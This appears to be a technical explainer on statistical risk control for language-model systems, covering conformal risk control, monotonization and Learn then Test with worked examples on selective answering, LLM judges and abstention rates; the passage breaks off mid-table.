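For the linearized selective loss of Angelopoulos, monotonization is useless. Withholding a right answer has a loss of α, and the strictest threshold withholds every answer, so the maximum for a right answer is always α:

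| Model's answer | Loss if the system answers | Loss if it declines | Monotonized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | α | α at every threshold |
| Wrong | 1 | α | unchanged |

We can put these values into the rule. Let w be the number of calibration questions that the system answers wrongly at some threshold. Each of those has a loss of 1, and each of the other n − w has a loss of α. The threshold passes if

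(w + α(n − w) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

(1 − α)(w + 1) ≤ 0,

which is impossible for any target below 1. No threshold passes, so the system declines every question. This happens even if the model answered a million calibration questions without a mistake.

This happens because the monotonized loss is never lower than the loss at the strictest threshold. Here that loss is already α, which leaves no room for the correction for the new case. A safety filter whose loss includes refusals has a similar problem. In the earlier example, the average monotonized loss is at least 0.095 at every setting, although the actual average loss at the moderate setting was 0.014.

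Ending the grid at a threshold where the system still answers some questions doesn't solve the problem. Right answers given at that threshold would avoid the penalty of α, but wrong ones would have a loss of 1, so the endpoint would no longer be safe.

### Monotonizing the average instead

A less conservative method is to average the losses first and then take the maximum over stricter thresholds. A threshold passes if the average calibration loss is low enough there and at every stricter threshold. This is the same as starting at the strictest threshold and relaxing it until the first failure. For the gate with ten settings, the averages all stay near 4%, so with enough data the loosest setting passes.

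The guarantee is weaker, however. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove only that the expected loss is at most α in the limit of infinite calibration data. They say they do not know whether the method, with the usual correction for the new case, controls the risk in finite samples. In 2026, Aldirawi and colleagues still described its guarantee as only asymptotic.

A small example shows that the finite-sample guarantee does not hold in general. Take α = 0.1, 999 calibration cases and only two thresholds. At the looser one, the loss is 1 with probability 0.107 and 0 otherwise. At the stricter one, it is 0.099 on every case, so the endpoint is safe. The looser threshold passes if it makes at most 99 errors, which happens in about 23% of calibration draws. The expected loss is therefore

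0.099 + 0.226 × (0.107 − 0.099) ≈ 0.1008.

The formula in Angelopoulos and colleagues is slightly stricter and allows only 98 errors, but it still gives about 0.1006. This agrees with the report by Prinster and colleagues that searching from the strict end is not enough by itself.

The excess in the example is tiny, and it can't be large when there are many independent cases and few thresholds. The bound that Aldirawi and colleagues prove for the uncorrected rule also covers this method, because their proof requires only that the selected threshold either passes the test or is the safe endpoint.

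Averaging first does not solve the problem for the selective error either. With the correction for the new case, the system still declines everything, because the average loss at the strictest threshold is already α. Without the correction, a threshold passes if the selective error on the calibration set is at most α at that threshold and every stricter one. On the ten ranked answers from the earlier example, with a target of 0.25, this rule keeps only the most confident answer.

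The uncorrected version can also satisfy its asymptotic guarantee without being reliable. Suppose again that the confidence score is uninformative and the model gets 20% of questions wrong. For a target of 10%, the search from the strict end usually stops within the first few calibration questions. As the calibration set grows, the share of questions the system answers shrinks towards zero. The linearized loss approaches α, as the theorem requires, but 20% of the answers the system gives are still wrong.

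### A language model application

Monotonization is more useful when abstaining has zero loss. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to control how often a language model's response contains a false claim. The method samples several whole responses, discards those that score below the threshold and returns one of the rest at random. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter instead deletes doubtful claims from a finished response.

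A second language model estimates how likely each claim in a response is to be true, assuming that the earlier ones are, and the response's score is the product of these estimates. The system can also abstain, whatever the threshold. This option starts with a fixed probability, 0.1 in the main experiments, and the sampled responses share the rest equally. After filtering, the system rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Drawing from them approximates sampling from the posterior, which is the model's own distribution restricted to responses that pass the threshold, together with the option to abstain.

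The loss on a prompt is the probability that the system returns a response with a false claim. It can rise when a stricter threshold discards a correct response but keeps a false one. As an invented example, suppose the model samples five responses which, from highest to lowest score, are correct, false, correct, correct and false:

| Responses kept | False ones among them | Loss | Monotonized loss |
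|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Emmenegger and colleagues monotonize this loss separately for each calibration prompt and apply the ordinary rule with B = 1. If the prompts are exchangeable, their theorem guarantees that the expected loss on a new prompt is at most α, however poor the scores are. The system must handle the new prompt as it handled the calibration prompts, sampling the same number of responses and choosing among those that pass.

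If the system instead draws from the exact posterior, for example by sampling until a response passes or it abstains, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many sampled responses per prompt. Emmenegger and colleagues tested a version of this with at most 50 attempts per prompt and counted any prompt that ran out of attempts as a false response. The method met its targets with abstention probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, but missed the strictest targets when those probabilities were much smaller.

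The abstention probability also limits how much monotonization can increase the loss. Suppose the model samples 20 responses and only the one with the highest score is false. At the loosest threshold the loss is 0.045, but the monotonized loss is 0.31, because a very strict threshold would keep only the false response and the option to abstain. With an abstention probability of 0.01, the monotonized loss would be 0.83.

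The experiments covered 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 20 responses to each prompt, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled them true or false. Emmenegger and colleagues averaged their results over ten random splits, each with 50 prompts used for testing and the rest for calibration. The method met every target on both tasks. They report that the loss was already close to monotone and that monotonizing it made the method only slightly more conservative.

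They also compared the usefulness of posterior sampling with that of their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter. On mathematics, the filter left very many solutions incomplete when the target required at least 60% of outputs to be free of false claims. Posterior sampling produced complete solutions more often at these targets, and as the target became stricter, a larger share of the solutions it gave were complete.

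The results for biographies were more mixed. At strict targets, GPT-5.4 rated those from posterior sampling higher than the filtered ones, but the filter scored higher when the average included abstentions. The biographies that posterior sampling returned were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim than those from the filter. The guarantee allows this because an abstention counts as zero loss. It limits the joint error, which is the probability that a response is returned and contains a false claim, rather than the share of returned responses that contain one.

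### Choosing a different loss

The developer can also drop the original loss and certify one that is monotone by design. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this in their question-answering experiment, where the system returns a list of possible answers. Their loss depends only on the answer in the list that best matches a reference answer. Adding answers can't worsen the best match, so the loss is monotone. But the loss ignores wrong answers, so it can be low even if the list contains one right answer and a hundred wrong ones.

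Other monotone losses also leave something out:

| What the user may care about | Monotone replacement | What the user is no longer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Share of given answers that are wrong | Share of all questions answered wrongly | That the answers given are reliable |
| Share of marked tumour pixels that are healthy | Share of tumour pixels missed | That the system marks little healthy tissue |
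| Harmful answers and needless refusals together | Harmful requests answered | That the system answers harmless requests |
| Harm over a whole agent run | Unsafe recorded actions that the gate lets through | That the agent does no harm after a block |

A monotonized loss is never lower than the original, so an upper bound on it also bounds the original. Another replacement loss can be lower than the original, as the joint error often is, and then its guarantee doesn't apply to the original.

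A developer who knows how often the system answers can sometimes recover a weaker bound on selective error. If the system answers at least half of all questions at whichever threshold the rule selects, an expected joint error of at most 5% implies an expected selective error of at most 10%. The developer can check the answer rate without labels, but can't force it to stay at half or more by removing the stricter thresholds, because the rule would then lose its safe endpoint.

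## How does Learn then Test give a guarantee without monotonicity?

Conformal risk control can fail on a non-monotone loss because it searches many noisy averages and uses the one it selects without correcting for the search. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), the method that Wynn and colleagues used for early exiting, requires separate evidence for each threshold. Its tools come from multiple hypothesis testing, which medical statisticians use when a clinical trial measures several outcomes. Its guarantee holds with high probability rather than in expectation.

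### Testing one threshold at a time

1. Choose a finite list of m thresholds without looking at the calibration data.
2. For each threshold, take "the risk exceeds α" as the null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data give strong evidence against it.
3. Compute a p-value for each threshold from the calibration losses at that threshold.
4. Reject null hypotheses by a procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of declaring at least one unsafe threshold safe, at or below δ.
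5. Deploy any threshold whose null hypothesis the procedure rejected. We can call such a threshold certified.

A p-value is valid if an unsafe threshold gets a p-value of u or less with probability at most u, for every u between 0 and 1. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the threshold is safe.

The simplest procedure for step 4 is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a threshold if its p-value is at most δ/m. Each unsafe threshold passes with probability at most δ/m, and there are at most m of them, so the probability that any of them passes is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every certified threshold is safe, and the developer can choose among them in any way, even by using the same calibration data to pick the most useful one.

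Each p-value in this proof depends on only one threshold, and adding up the probabilities is valid however the losses at different thresholds are related. The proof therefore never compares the losses at two thresholds, whereas the proof of conformal risk control had to compare the new case's loss at λ̂ with its loss at λ′.

In the coin-flip example with 99 cases and a thousand unsafe thresholds, conformal risk control selected an unsafe threshold in 93% of calibration draws. For δ = 0.1, the Bonferroni cut-off is about 0.0001, and by an exact binomial calculation a threshold passes only if it makes no errors on the 99 calibration cases. The unsafe thresholds each have a risk of 20%, so the chance that any of the thousand passes is less than one in a million. If their risk were only just above the 10% target, the chance would be about 3%, which is still below δ.

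The proof also covers an agent that has to be rerun with fresh randomness at every threshold, which is why monotonization took so much computation. It covers the gate with ten settings too, where monotonization left only two usable. With 1,000 calibration tasks and an average loss near 0.04 at each setting, Learn then Test certifies all ten.

### From an average loss to a p-value

Suppose the losses lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of n independent losses falls well below its true mean: it falls x or more below with probability at most exp(−2nx²). If the average calibration loss R̂ is below α, this gives the p-value

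p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²).

If R̂ is α or more, the p-value is 1.

The p-value is valid because an unsafe threshold, whose risk R is above α, has a p-value of u or less with probability at most u. Such a p-value requires R̂ to lie at least x = √(log(1/u)/(2n)) below α, and therefore at least x below R, which happens with probability at most exp(−2nx²) = u.

The formula is simple but wasteful, because averages vary less when the risk is near 0 than when it is near 0.5, and the formula ignores this. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is the smaller of two quantities:

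- exp(−n·h(R̂, α)), where h(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). This is a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality, again for R̂ below α.
- e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉), where Bin(n, α) is the number of errors in n independent cases that each have error probability α, and ⌈nR̂⌉ is the total calibration loss rounded up.

The factor e, about 2.718, allows for losses between 0 and 1. If every loss is exactly 0 or 1, the developer can drop the factor and use the binomial probability.

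Alvarez (2024), in *A distribution-free valid p-value for finite samples of bounded random variables*, replaces e with a factor that depends on how far the average loss is below the target. For 100 calibration cases with an average loss of 0.04 and a target of 0.1, the p-values are:

| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 0.487 |
| Tighter Hoeffding | 0.080 |
| Bentkus | 0.064 |
| Alvarez | 0.038 |
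| Exact binomial (losses of 0 or 1 only) | 0.024 |

Alvarez's p-value is larger than the others when the average loss is close to the target, so it is most useful for thresholds whose average loss is well below the target.

These p-values for fractional losses don't account for how much the losses vary from case to case. The average loss would estimate the risk far more precisely if every case had a loss of 0.09 than if 9% of cases had a loss of 1 and the rest had a loss of 0. Bates and colleagues recommend a bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that adapts to the variance, and found it the best of those they compared for bounded losses. For losses of 0 or 1, they recommend the exact binomial calculation.

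### Five thresholds

Suppose a developer tests five thresholds on 1,000 calibration cases, with α = δ = 0.1 and the simple Hoeffding p-value. The fourth threshold is looser than the third but has a lower average loss, so the loss is not monotone.

| Threshold | Average loss | p-value | Bonferroni (cut-off 0.02) | Fixed sequence (cut-off 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strictest) | 0.02 | 0.000003 | certified | certified |
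| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0067 | certified | certified |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.449 | not certified | not certified, testing stops |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.0007 | certified | not tested |
| 5 (loosest) | 0.12 | 1 | not certified | not tested |

Bonferroni certifies the first, second and fourth thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing (last column) tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, here from strict to loose. It uses the full level δ for each test and stops at the first failure, so it never reaches the fourth threshold.

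Fixed-sequence testing can test each threshold at the full level δ because the first mistake can only happen at the first unsafe threshold in the order. The procedure can't certify any unsafe threshold without certifying that one, and it certifies that one with probability at most δ. Which threshold this is depends only on the population and the fixed order, not on the calibration data. The proof doesn't require the later thresholds to be unsafe.

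With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the procedure would have certified the fourth threshold before stopping at the third. Both orders are valid, but the choice affects which safe thresholds the developer finds. The developer cannot switch to the better order after seeing the losses, because the first unsafe threshold in the order would then depend on the data.

*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) shows that a good testing order can help. In 300 calibration trials, Bonferroni never certified a policy at the main target, while fixed-sequence testing certified one in 23 trials with one order and 22 with another, both learned from other problems.

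A sharper p-value can also change which thresholds are certified. With Hoeffding–Bentkus, the third threshold's p-value falls from 0.449 to 0.048. Fixed-sequence testing then certifies the third threshold and the fourth, while Bonferroni still does not certify the third. If all losses are 0 or 1, the third threshold's exact p-value is 0.018, and both procedures certify the first four thresholds.

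### Several starting points and graphs

A developer who expects safe thresholds in more than one region can start fixed-sequence testing at several points chosen in advance. With k starting points, each search uses level δ/k. A search makes a mistake only if it certifies the first unsafe threshold it reaches, which happens with probability at most δ/k, so the chance of a mistake in any of the k searches is at most δ.

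In the five-threshold example with simple Hoeffding p-values, we can run two searches, each at level 0.05, starting at thresholds 1 and 4. The first search certifies thresholds 1 and 2 and stops at 3. The second certifies 4 and stops at 5. If the second search had started at threshold 3, it would have failed immediately and missed threshold 4.

*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* applies the same argument to several families of rules for ending a model's reasoning early. Each family has its own fixed testing order and an equal share of δ. After testing, the developer can deploy any certified rule from any family.

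Graph-based testing is more general. It gives each threshold a share of δ as its starting budget. When the procedure certifies a threshold, it passes that threshold's budget to others along arrows the developer drew beforehand. In one version, called the fallback procedure, the thresholds form a chain and each certified threshold passes its whole budget to the next.

With Hoeffding–Bentkus p-values, the five thresholds would each start with 0.02:

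1. The first threshold passes and hands on its budget, so the second has 0.04.
2. The second passes, so the third has 0.06.
3. The third passes because its p-value is 0.048. Bonferroni would have held it to 0.02.
4. The fourth passes with a budget of 0.08, and the fifth fails.

With simple Hoeffding p-values, the third threshold fails even with its larger budget, but the fourth passes with its own budget of 0.02. The fallback procedure therefore certifies the fourth threshold with either type of p-value, while fixed-sequence testing from the strict end certifies it only with the sharper one.

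Until graph-based testing makes its first mistake, it has certified only safe thresholds. Up to that point, an unsafe threshold's budget cannot exceed what it would be if every safe threshold had passed on its budget. These maximum budgets depend on the graph and the population but not on the calibration data, and they sum to at most δ. So the chance that any unsafe threshold has a p-value within its maximum budget is at most δ.

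Angelopoulos and colleagues tested graph-based procedures on image recognition, with one threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images and another for the size of the set of possible labels. They calibrated on 8,000 images with δ = 0.1 and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits. The risks exceeded their targets in 10% of splits, the maximum that δ allows.

### More than one risk or setting

Learn then Test can cap a safety filter's harmful answers and needless refusals without combining them into one loss. The null hypothesis becomes "at least one risk exceeds its cap", and its p-value is the larger of the two risks' p-values. If a filter setting has p-values of 0.004 for harmful answers and 0.03 for refusals, the combined p-value is 0.03.

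The combined p-value needs no correction for the number of risks. If one risk exceeds its cap, the combined p-value is at least as large as the p-value for that risk, so it is no more likely to be small. If no setting meets both caps, the method will probably certify nothing.

The list can also contain combinations of several thresholds, different prompts or separately trained models. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 3,000 images to calibrate an object detector with three thresholds and three risks, over a grid of 6,250 combinations.

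Such lists often have no natural order from strict to loose. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, learn an order by splitting the calibration data. They use the first part to find settings that no other setting beats on every objective, and rank these by how safe they look. They then run fixed-sequence testing on the second part. The proof still applies because the order doesn't depend on the data used to compute the final p-values. They used this method to speed up language models by limiting how many layers, attention heads and input tokens the models process.

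### The search of Bates and colleagues

Learn then Test developed from risk-controlling prediction sets, an earlier method that assumes the risk is monotone. That method starts at the strictest threshold and searches using an upper confidence bound on the risk. Bates and colleagues write that without monotonicity they would need a bound that holds at all thresholds simultaneously.

On a finite grid, however, their search is the same as fixed-sequence testing:

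1. An upper confidence bound at level 1 − δ consists of the largest risk that the calibration losses do not rule out at level δ.
2. The bound is therefore below α exactly when the p-value for "the risk exceeds α" is below δ, apart from ties at the boundary.
3. Lowering the threshold until the bound first reaches α means testing from strict to loose and stopping at the first failure.

So if the developer fixes the grid in advance, the search remains valid even when the risk is not monotone. Wynn and colleagues found non-monotone curves for early exiting, so the theorem of Bates and colleagues does not apply to that task, but such a search is still valid.

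Monotonicity still affects how many safe thresholds the search finds. If the risk is monotone, every threshold looser than the first unsafe one is also unsafe, so the search can stop there without missing any safe ones. A risk that rises and falls can have safe thresholds beyond that point, which the search would miss. Learn then Test lets the developer reach them with a Bonferroni correction, several starting points or a graph-based procedure.

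The search must also check every threshold along the way. If the loss were monotone, a developer could skip to the loosest threshold whose bound is below α, because all stricter ones would pass too. Skipping ahead with a non-monotone loss can select a threshold that passed only by luck, which is the same problem that broke conformal risk control.

### Certifying the selective error

Learn then Test can certify the selective error directly, which monotonization could not do. Suppose the system answers k calibration questions at some threshold and gets w of them wrong. Given k, the number of wrong answers is binomial, with an error probability equal to the selective error at that threshold. The p-value is therefore

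p = P(Bin(k, α) ≤ w).

If a system answers 400 of 1,000 calibration questions and gets 20 wrong, the selective error in the sample is 5%. For a target of 10%, the p-value is about 0.0002, so the threshold passes easily. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this test to language models. Each of 20 candidate thresholds is tested at level δ/20, and the system abstains if none passes.

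The test needs enough answers at each threshold. With no errors in k answers, the p-value for a 10% target is 0.9ᵏ, which falls below 0.1 only when k is at least 22. Fixed-sequence testing from the strict end runs into this problem because the strictest thresholds allow almost no answers. The first test would fail for lack of data, and the search would end before reaching a threshold with enough answers.

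Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by leaving out thresholds at which the model answers fewer than 25 calibration cases, and Kotte sets the minimum at 20. These exclusions depend on the confidence scores but not on whether the answers were right. But the number of answers at one threshold can give some information about which answers remain at the next, so the binomial calculation may no longer be exact. Choosing the starting threshold from separate data is safer.

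In the earlier example with an uninformative confidence score and a 20% error rate, conformal risk control selected some threshold by luck in about 19% of draws. If fixed-sequence testing starts at a threshold where the model answers 25 calibration questions, that threshold passes only if all 25 answers are right, which happens in about 0.4% of draws. In nearly all the others, the developer learns that the data do not support a 10% selective error.

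### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better, because asking people to compare millions of pairs would be too expensive. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses fixed-sequence testing to decide when to trust such a judge. The loss is 1 if the judge disagrees with the human majority. The risk is again the selective error, which here is the share of disagreements among the pairs the model judges, and the paper tests it with an exact binomial bound.

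The confidence score comes from simulating several annotators. The judge gets a few examples of one annotator's choices and assigns a probability to each verdict, then does the same with examples from other annotators. The score is the average probability of the preferred verdict. On one chat benchmark, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 0.217 to 0.095.

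Jung and colleagues use a sequence of language-model judges, starting with a cheap one. Each judge passes a pair on to the next, stronger judge when its confidence is below its threshold. They used Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo, and the system gave no verdict if none of the three was confident enough. Passing pairs on in this way makes the loss non-monotone. Jung and colleagues calibrate each judge's threshold separately at level δ/3, using the pairs that earlier judges passed on. If each judge's selective error is at most α, the whole system's selective error is also at most α.

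They compared this with choosing the loosest threshold whose calibration error was below α, without a statistical test. They used δ = 0.1 and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits. The calibration sets contained 500 pairs for the first two data sets and 392 for the third.

| Data set | Target agreement | Method | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of forum posts | 90% | GPT-4, no test | 57.7% | 47.5% |
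| | | Three judges, tested | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | GPT-4, no test | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | | Three judges, tested | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J | 80% | GPT-4, no test | 42.9% | 56.5% |
| | | Three judges, tested | 42.6% | 90.2% |

About half of the runs missed the target without a test, while about 90% met it with one, as δ = 0.1 requires. The system judged about as many pairs with the test as without it. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts.

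The success rates match the theory, but the average agreement does not fit the procedure as described. On Chatbot Arena it was 85.8%, less than one point above the target. A single judge that evaluated 63.2% of the 500 calibration pairs could pass an exact test at level 0.1 only if it made at most 38 errors in 316 verdicts, or 12%. Average agreement should therefore be nearer 88%, and higher still when three judges share δ.

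The proof also has two gaps. First, it takes a confidence bound that holds for a fixed threshold and applies it to the threshold the search selected, which is not valid in general. The fixed order repairs this for a single judge, by the argument about the first unsafe threshold. Second, in the cascade, the first judge's threshold determines which pairs the second judge receives, and the developer chose that threshold using the same calibration labels. A separate calibration set for each judge would solve this.

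Jung and colleagues say they can use fixed-sequence testing because the risk is nearly monotone. With a single judge, the proof does not need even approximate monotonicity, but a nearly monotone risk makes testing from the strict end more likely to find useful thresholds.

### What the method still assumes

Learn then Test does not require monotonicity, but it does require the calibration cases to be independent draws from the population that the system will serve. Conformal risk control requires only that the cases be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition.

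Answers to the same problem are not independent draws. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, the data contained an average of 4.74 answers to each of 492 problems, and the correlation between errors on the same problem was 0.45. By a standard approximation, these roughly 2,300 answers are about as informative as 870 independent ones. A binomial test that treated every answer as independent would give p-values that are too small, but keeping one answer per problem avoids this.

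A change in the population after calibration also removes the guarantee, though the effect may be small. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on responses from one group of chatbots and tested them on responses from another. For every target they set, more than 90% of runs still met it.

The p-values above require bounded losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a p-value for unbounded losses with finite variance, but it is valid only in the limit of large samples.

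The developer must choose the list and the order without using the calibration data. This is easy to get wrong. Kotte reports that an earlier version of the software searched the whole grid without the fixed-sequence rule and let the data determine where the grid ended. The published results come from a corrected version.

Unlike conformal risk control, Learn then Test doesn't require a safe endpoint. But if no threshold passes, it certifies nothing, and the developer needs another reason to believe the fallback is safe. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, the fallback is to let the model finish its reasoning, which has zero loss by definition. If a medical system can harm people by declining urgent questions, declining everything would also need to pass a test.

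## What does Learn then Test cost?

Learn then Test makes a system less useful because a threshold passes only if its average calibration loss is well below the target, and such thresholds usually leave more questions unanswered. We can measure this effect by the highest average calibration loss at which a threshold still passes.

### The highest loss that passes

To estimate how many questions each limit leaves unanswered, suppose a model's error rate rises linearly from 0 on its most confident answers to 50% on its least confident ones. It then gets 25% of all questions wrong. If it answers only the most confident share c of questions, its joint error is c²/4. The table uses α = δ = 0.1 and B = 1, and its last column assumes that a threshold lies close to each limit.

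| Rule | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Unanswered per 1,000 questions, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.100 | 370 |
| One test, simple Hoeffding | none | 0.066 | 0.089 | 486 |
| One test, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.042 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 427 |
| One test, exact binomial | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.096 | 410 |
| Bonferroni over 100 thresholds, simple Hoeffding | none | 0.041 | 0.081 | 594 |
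| Bonferroni over 100 thresholds, Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.090 | 478 |
| Bonferroni over 100 thresholds, exact binomial | 0.010 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 467 |

The "one test" rows also apply to each step of fixed-sequence testing. The exact binomial rows apply only to losses of 0 or 1.

With 1,000 calibration cases, moving from conformal risk control to one exact test leaves 40 more questions in every 1,000 unanswered. Moving to Bonferroni with the simple Hoeffding p-value leaves 224 more unanswered. Much of that larger increase comes from the crude p-value. Correcting for 100 thresholds with the exact binomial p-value can leave fewer questions unanswered than testing a single threshold with the simple Hoeffding p-value.

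Learn then Test leaves more questions unanswered than conformal risk control, especially when data is scarce. With 100 cases, conformal risk control leaves about 400 questions in 1,000 unanswered, while one exact test leaves about 550 and Bonferroni with exact tests leaves about 800. With 10,000 cases, the three methods leave about 370, 380 and 400 unanswered, respectively.

The joint error in this example is monotone, so conformal risk control also has a valid guarantee. For a non-monotone loss, its limit of 0.099 has no such guarantee. Learn then Test provides one, but leaves more questions unanswered.

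### How the margin scales

For simple Hoeffding p-values and m thresholds, the gap between the target and the highest passing loss is

√(log(m/δ) / (2n)),

with m = 1 for a single test. A hundred times as much data therefore makes the margin ten times smaller. For conformal risk control, the margin is about 0.9/n, which shrinks much faster. To accept an average loss of 0.09, conformal risk control needs 90 calibration cases, one Hoeffding test needs 11,513, and Bonferroni over 100 thresholds needs 34,539.

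The number of thresholds, m, matters much less because the margin depends on it only through a logarithm. Going from one threshold to 100 triples log(m/δ) when δ = 0.1, so the developer needs three times as much data to keep the same margin. With 1,000 cases, the margin is 0.059 for 100 thresholds, 0.076 for 10,000 and 0.090 for a million.

A p-value based on the tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller margin, roughly √(2α(1 − α)log(m/δ)/n). This is about 60% of the simple Hoeffding margin at a 10% target and about 20% at a 1% target, so the tighter form helps most when the safety target is strict.

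### When no threshold passes

If the calibration set is too small, no threshold can pass even with zero calibration errors. These are the smallest calibration sets with which one could pass at δ = 0.1:

| Target α | Conformal risk control | One test, exact binomial | Bonferroni over 100, exact binomial | One test, simple Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 66 | 116 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 688 | 11,513 |
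| 0.1% | 999 | 2,302 | 6,905 | 1,151,293 |

The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value has the same minimum as the exact binomial one, because the two are equal when there are no errors.

A developer needs more than the minimum number of calibration cases to have a good chance of finding a threshold that passes. Suppose a threshold has a true risk of 5%, half of the permitted 10%. With 100 calibration cases, it passes a single exact test in about 62% of calibration draws, but a Bonferroni correction over 100 thresholds reduces this to about 4%. The same threshold passes the conformal risk control rule in 97% of draws. With 1,000 cases, it passes all three in more than 99% of draws.

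If Learn then Test fails to certify a threshold, the threshold may still be safe, but the developer has to use a fallback. If there is no safe fallback, as with an agent that can leave a task half done even at its strictest setting, the developer has to collect more data or not deploy the system.

### Converting one guarantee into the other

The limits in the first table belong to different promises. Learn then Test with α = δ = 0.1 guarantees that the risk is at most 0.1 in at least 90% of calibration draws. In the remaining draws, the guarantee allows any risk up to B. The implied bound on the expected loss is

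(1 − δ)α + δB = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

This is nearly twice the bound that conformal risk control gives for a monotone loss. The actual expected loss is usually far lower, because a threshold that passes by luck tends to have a risk only slightly above the target. In the question-answering example with 1,000 cases and one exact test at each step, the system stops just before the 88th wrong answer, and its expected loss is 88/1,001, or about 0.088. In the same example, conformal risk control has an expected loss of almost exactly 0.1, but its risk exceeds 0.1 in about 48% of calibration draws.

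A developer can use Learn then Test to guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.1 by lowering both the risk target and δ. For example, a risk target of 1/11 and δ = 0.01 give 0.99/11 + 0.01 = 0.1. With 1,000 cases, one exact test then allows 69 errors, compared with 99 for conformal risk control.

A developer could use Markov's inequality to get the same high-probability guarantee from conformal risk control by setting its target to αδ = 0.01. This would allow only 9 errors in 1,000 cases, while a direct test allows 87, and it would also require a monotone loss.

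### The abstention that every valid rule needs

Part of the abstention seen with Learn then Test has nothing to do with testing. Let μ be the base error, the share of questions the model gets wrong if it answers all of them, and suppose the target for the selective error is α < μ. If the system answers a share p of questions:

1. Wrong answers that it gives make up at most αp of all questions, because the selective error is at most α.
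2. Questions that it declines but would have got wrong make up at most 1 − p, the share it declines.
3. These two groups contain all the questions the model gets wrong, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

Rearranging gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

For μ = 0.2 and α = 0.1, the system must decline at least 11.1% of questions, whatever statistical method it uses. A perfect confidence score achieves this minimum, because the system then declines only questions the model would have got wrong. A tenth of its answers to the remaining 88.9% are wrong, which just meets the target. For a joint-error target, the minimum is μ − α, or 10% in this example.

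With real scores, the system also has to decline questions it would have got right. In the model with steadily rising errors, μ is 0.25, so the minimum abstention rate is about 17%. But the selective error is c/4 when the system answers a share c of questions, so even a developer who knew the true error rates would have to decline 60% of them to bring the selective error down to 10%. With 1,000 calibration cases and typical error counts, a threshold passes one exact test only if the system declines about 70%. The base error accounts for 17 points of that abstention, the imperfect score for 43, and the test for about 10.

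Kotte derives this minimum and generalises it to losses whose largest possible value is M, where it becomes (μ − α)/(M − α). Kotte also tested how often current methods can certify anything, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on four tasks: finding names in text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions, and extracting data as JSON. The table gives average base errors on six of the eight data sets, the minimum abstention for a 10% target, and the ranking quality of the best confidence score. Ranking quality is the chance that the score puts a right output above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random.

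| Data set | Base error | Minimum abstention | Best ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in news (CoNLL) | 36% | 28% | 0.71 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 44% | 38% | 0.82 |
| Search-engine questions (NQ Open) | 80% | 78% | 0.81 |
| Science multiple choice | 52% | 46% | 0.60 |
| Humanities multiple choice | 33% | 26% | 0.67 |
| JSON extraction | 3% | 0% | 0.82 |

Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20% and δ = 0.1. Fixed-sequence testing with a Hoeffding bound certified a threshold for 51 of them, and the best of the three main methods did so for 80. Every certified threshold met its target on the test data. With the target relaxed to 40%, Kotte could certify thresholds for 28% of the model and score combinations on names, 13% on factual questions and 19% on multiple choice.

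The minimum explains only part of the low success rate, though Kotte treats the low rate as what one would expect from it. On CoNLL, the minimum would allow a system to answer up to 72% of the time. The rest of the difficulty must come from how the scores rank outputs, how the losses are distributed and how much data the tests need. Better models lower the minimum directly. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average base error fell from 49% with 3 billion parameters to 36% with 14 billion.

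### Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing in experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the two procedures on simulated data with 5,000 calibration cases, 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.1. The risk was V-shaped, falling below the target only in the middle of the range, and neighbouring thresholds had strongly correlated losses. They recorded the largest certified threshold, where a larger value meant a less conservative result:

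| Method | α = 0.10 | α = 0.15 | α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
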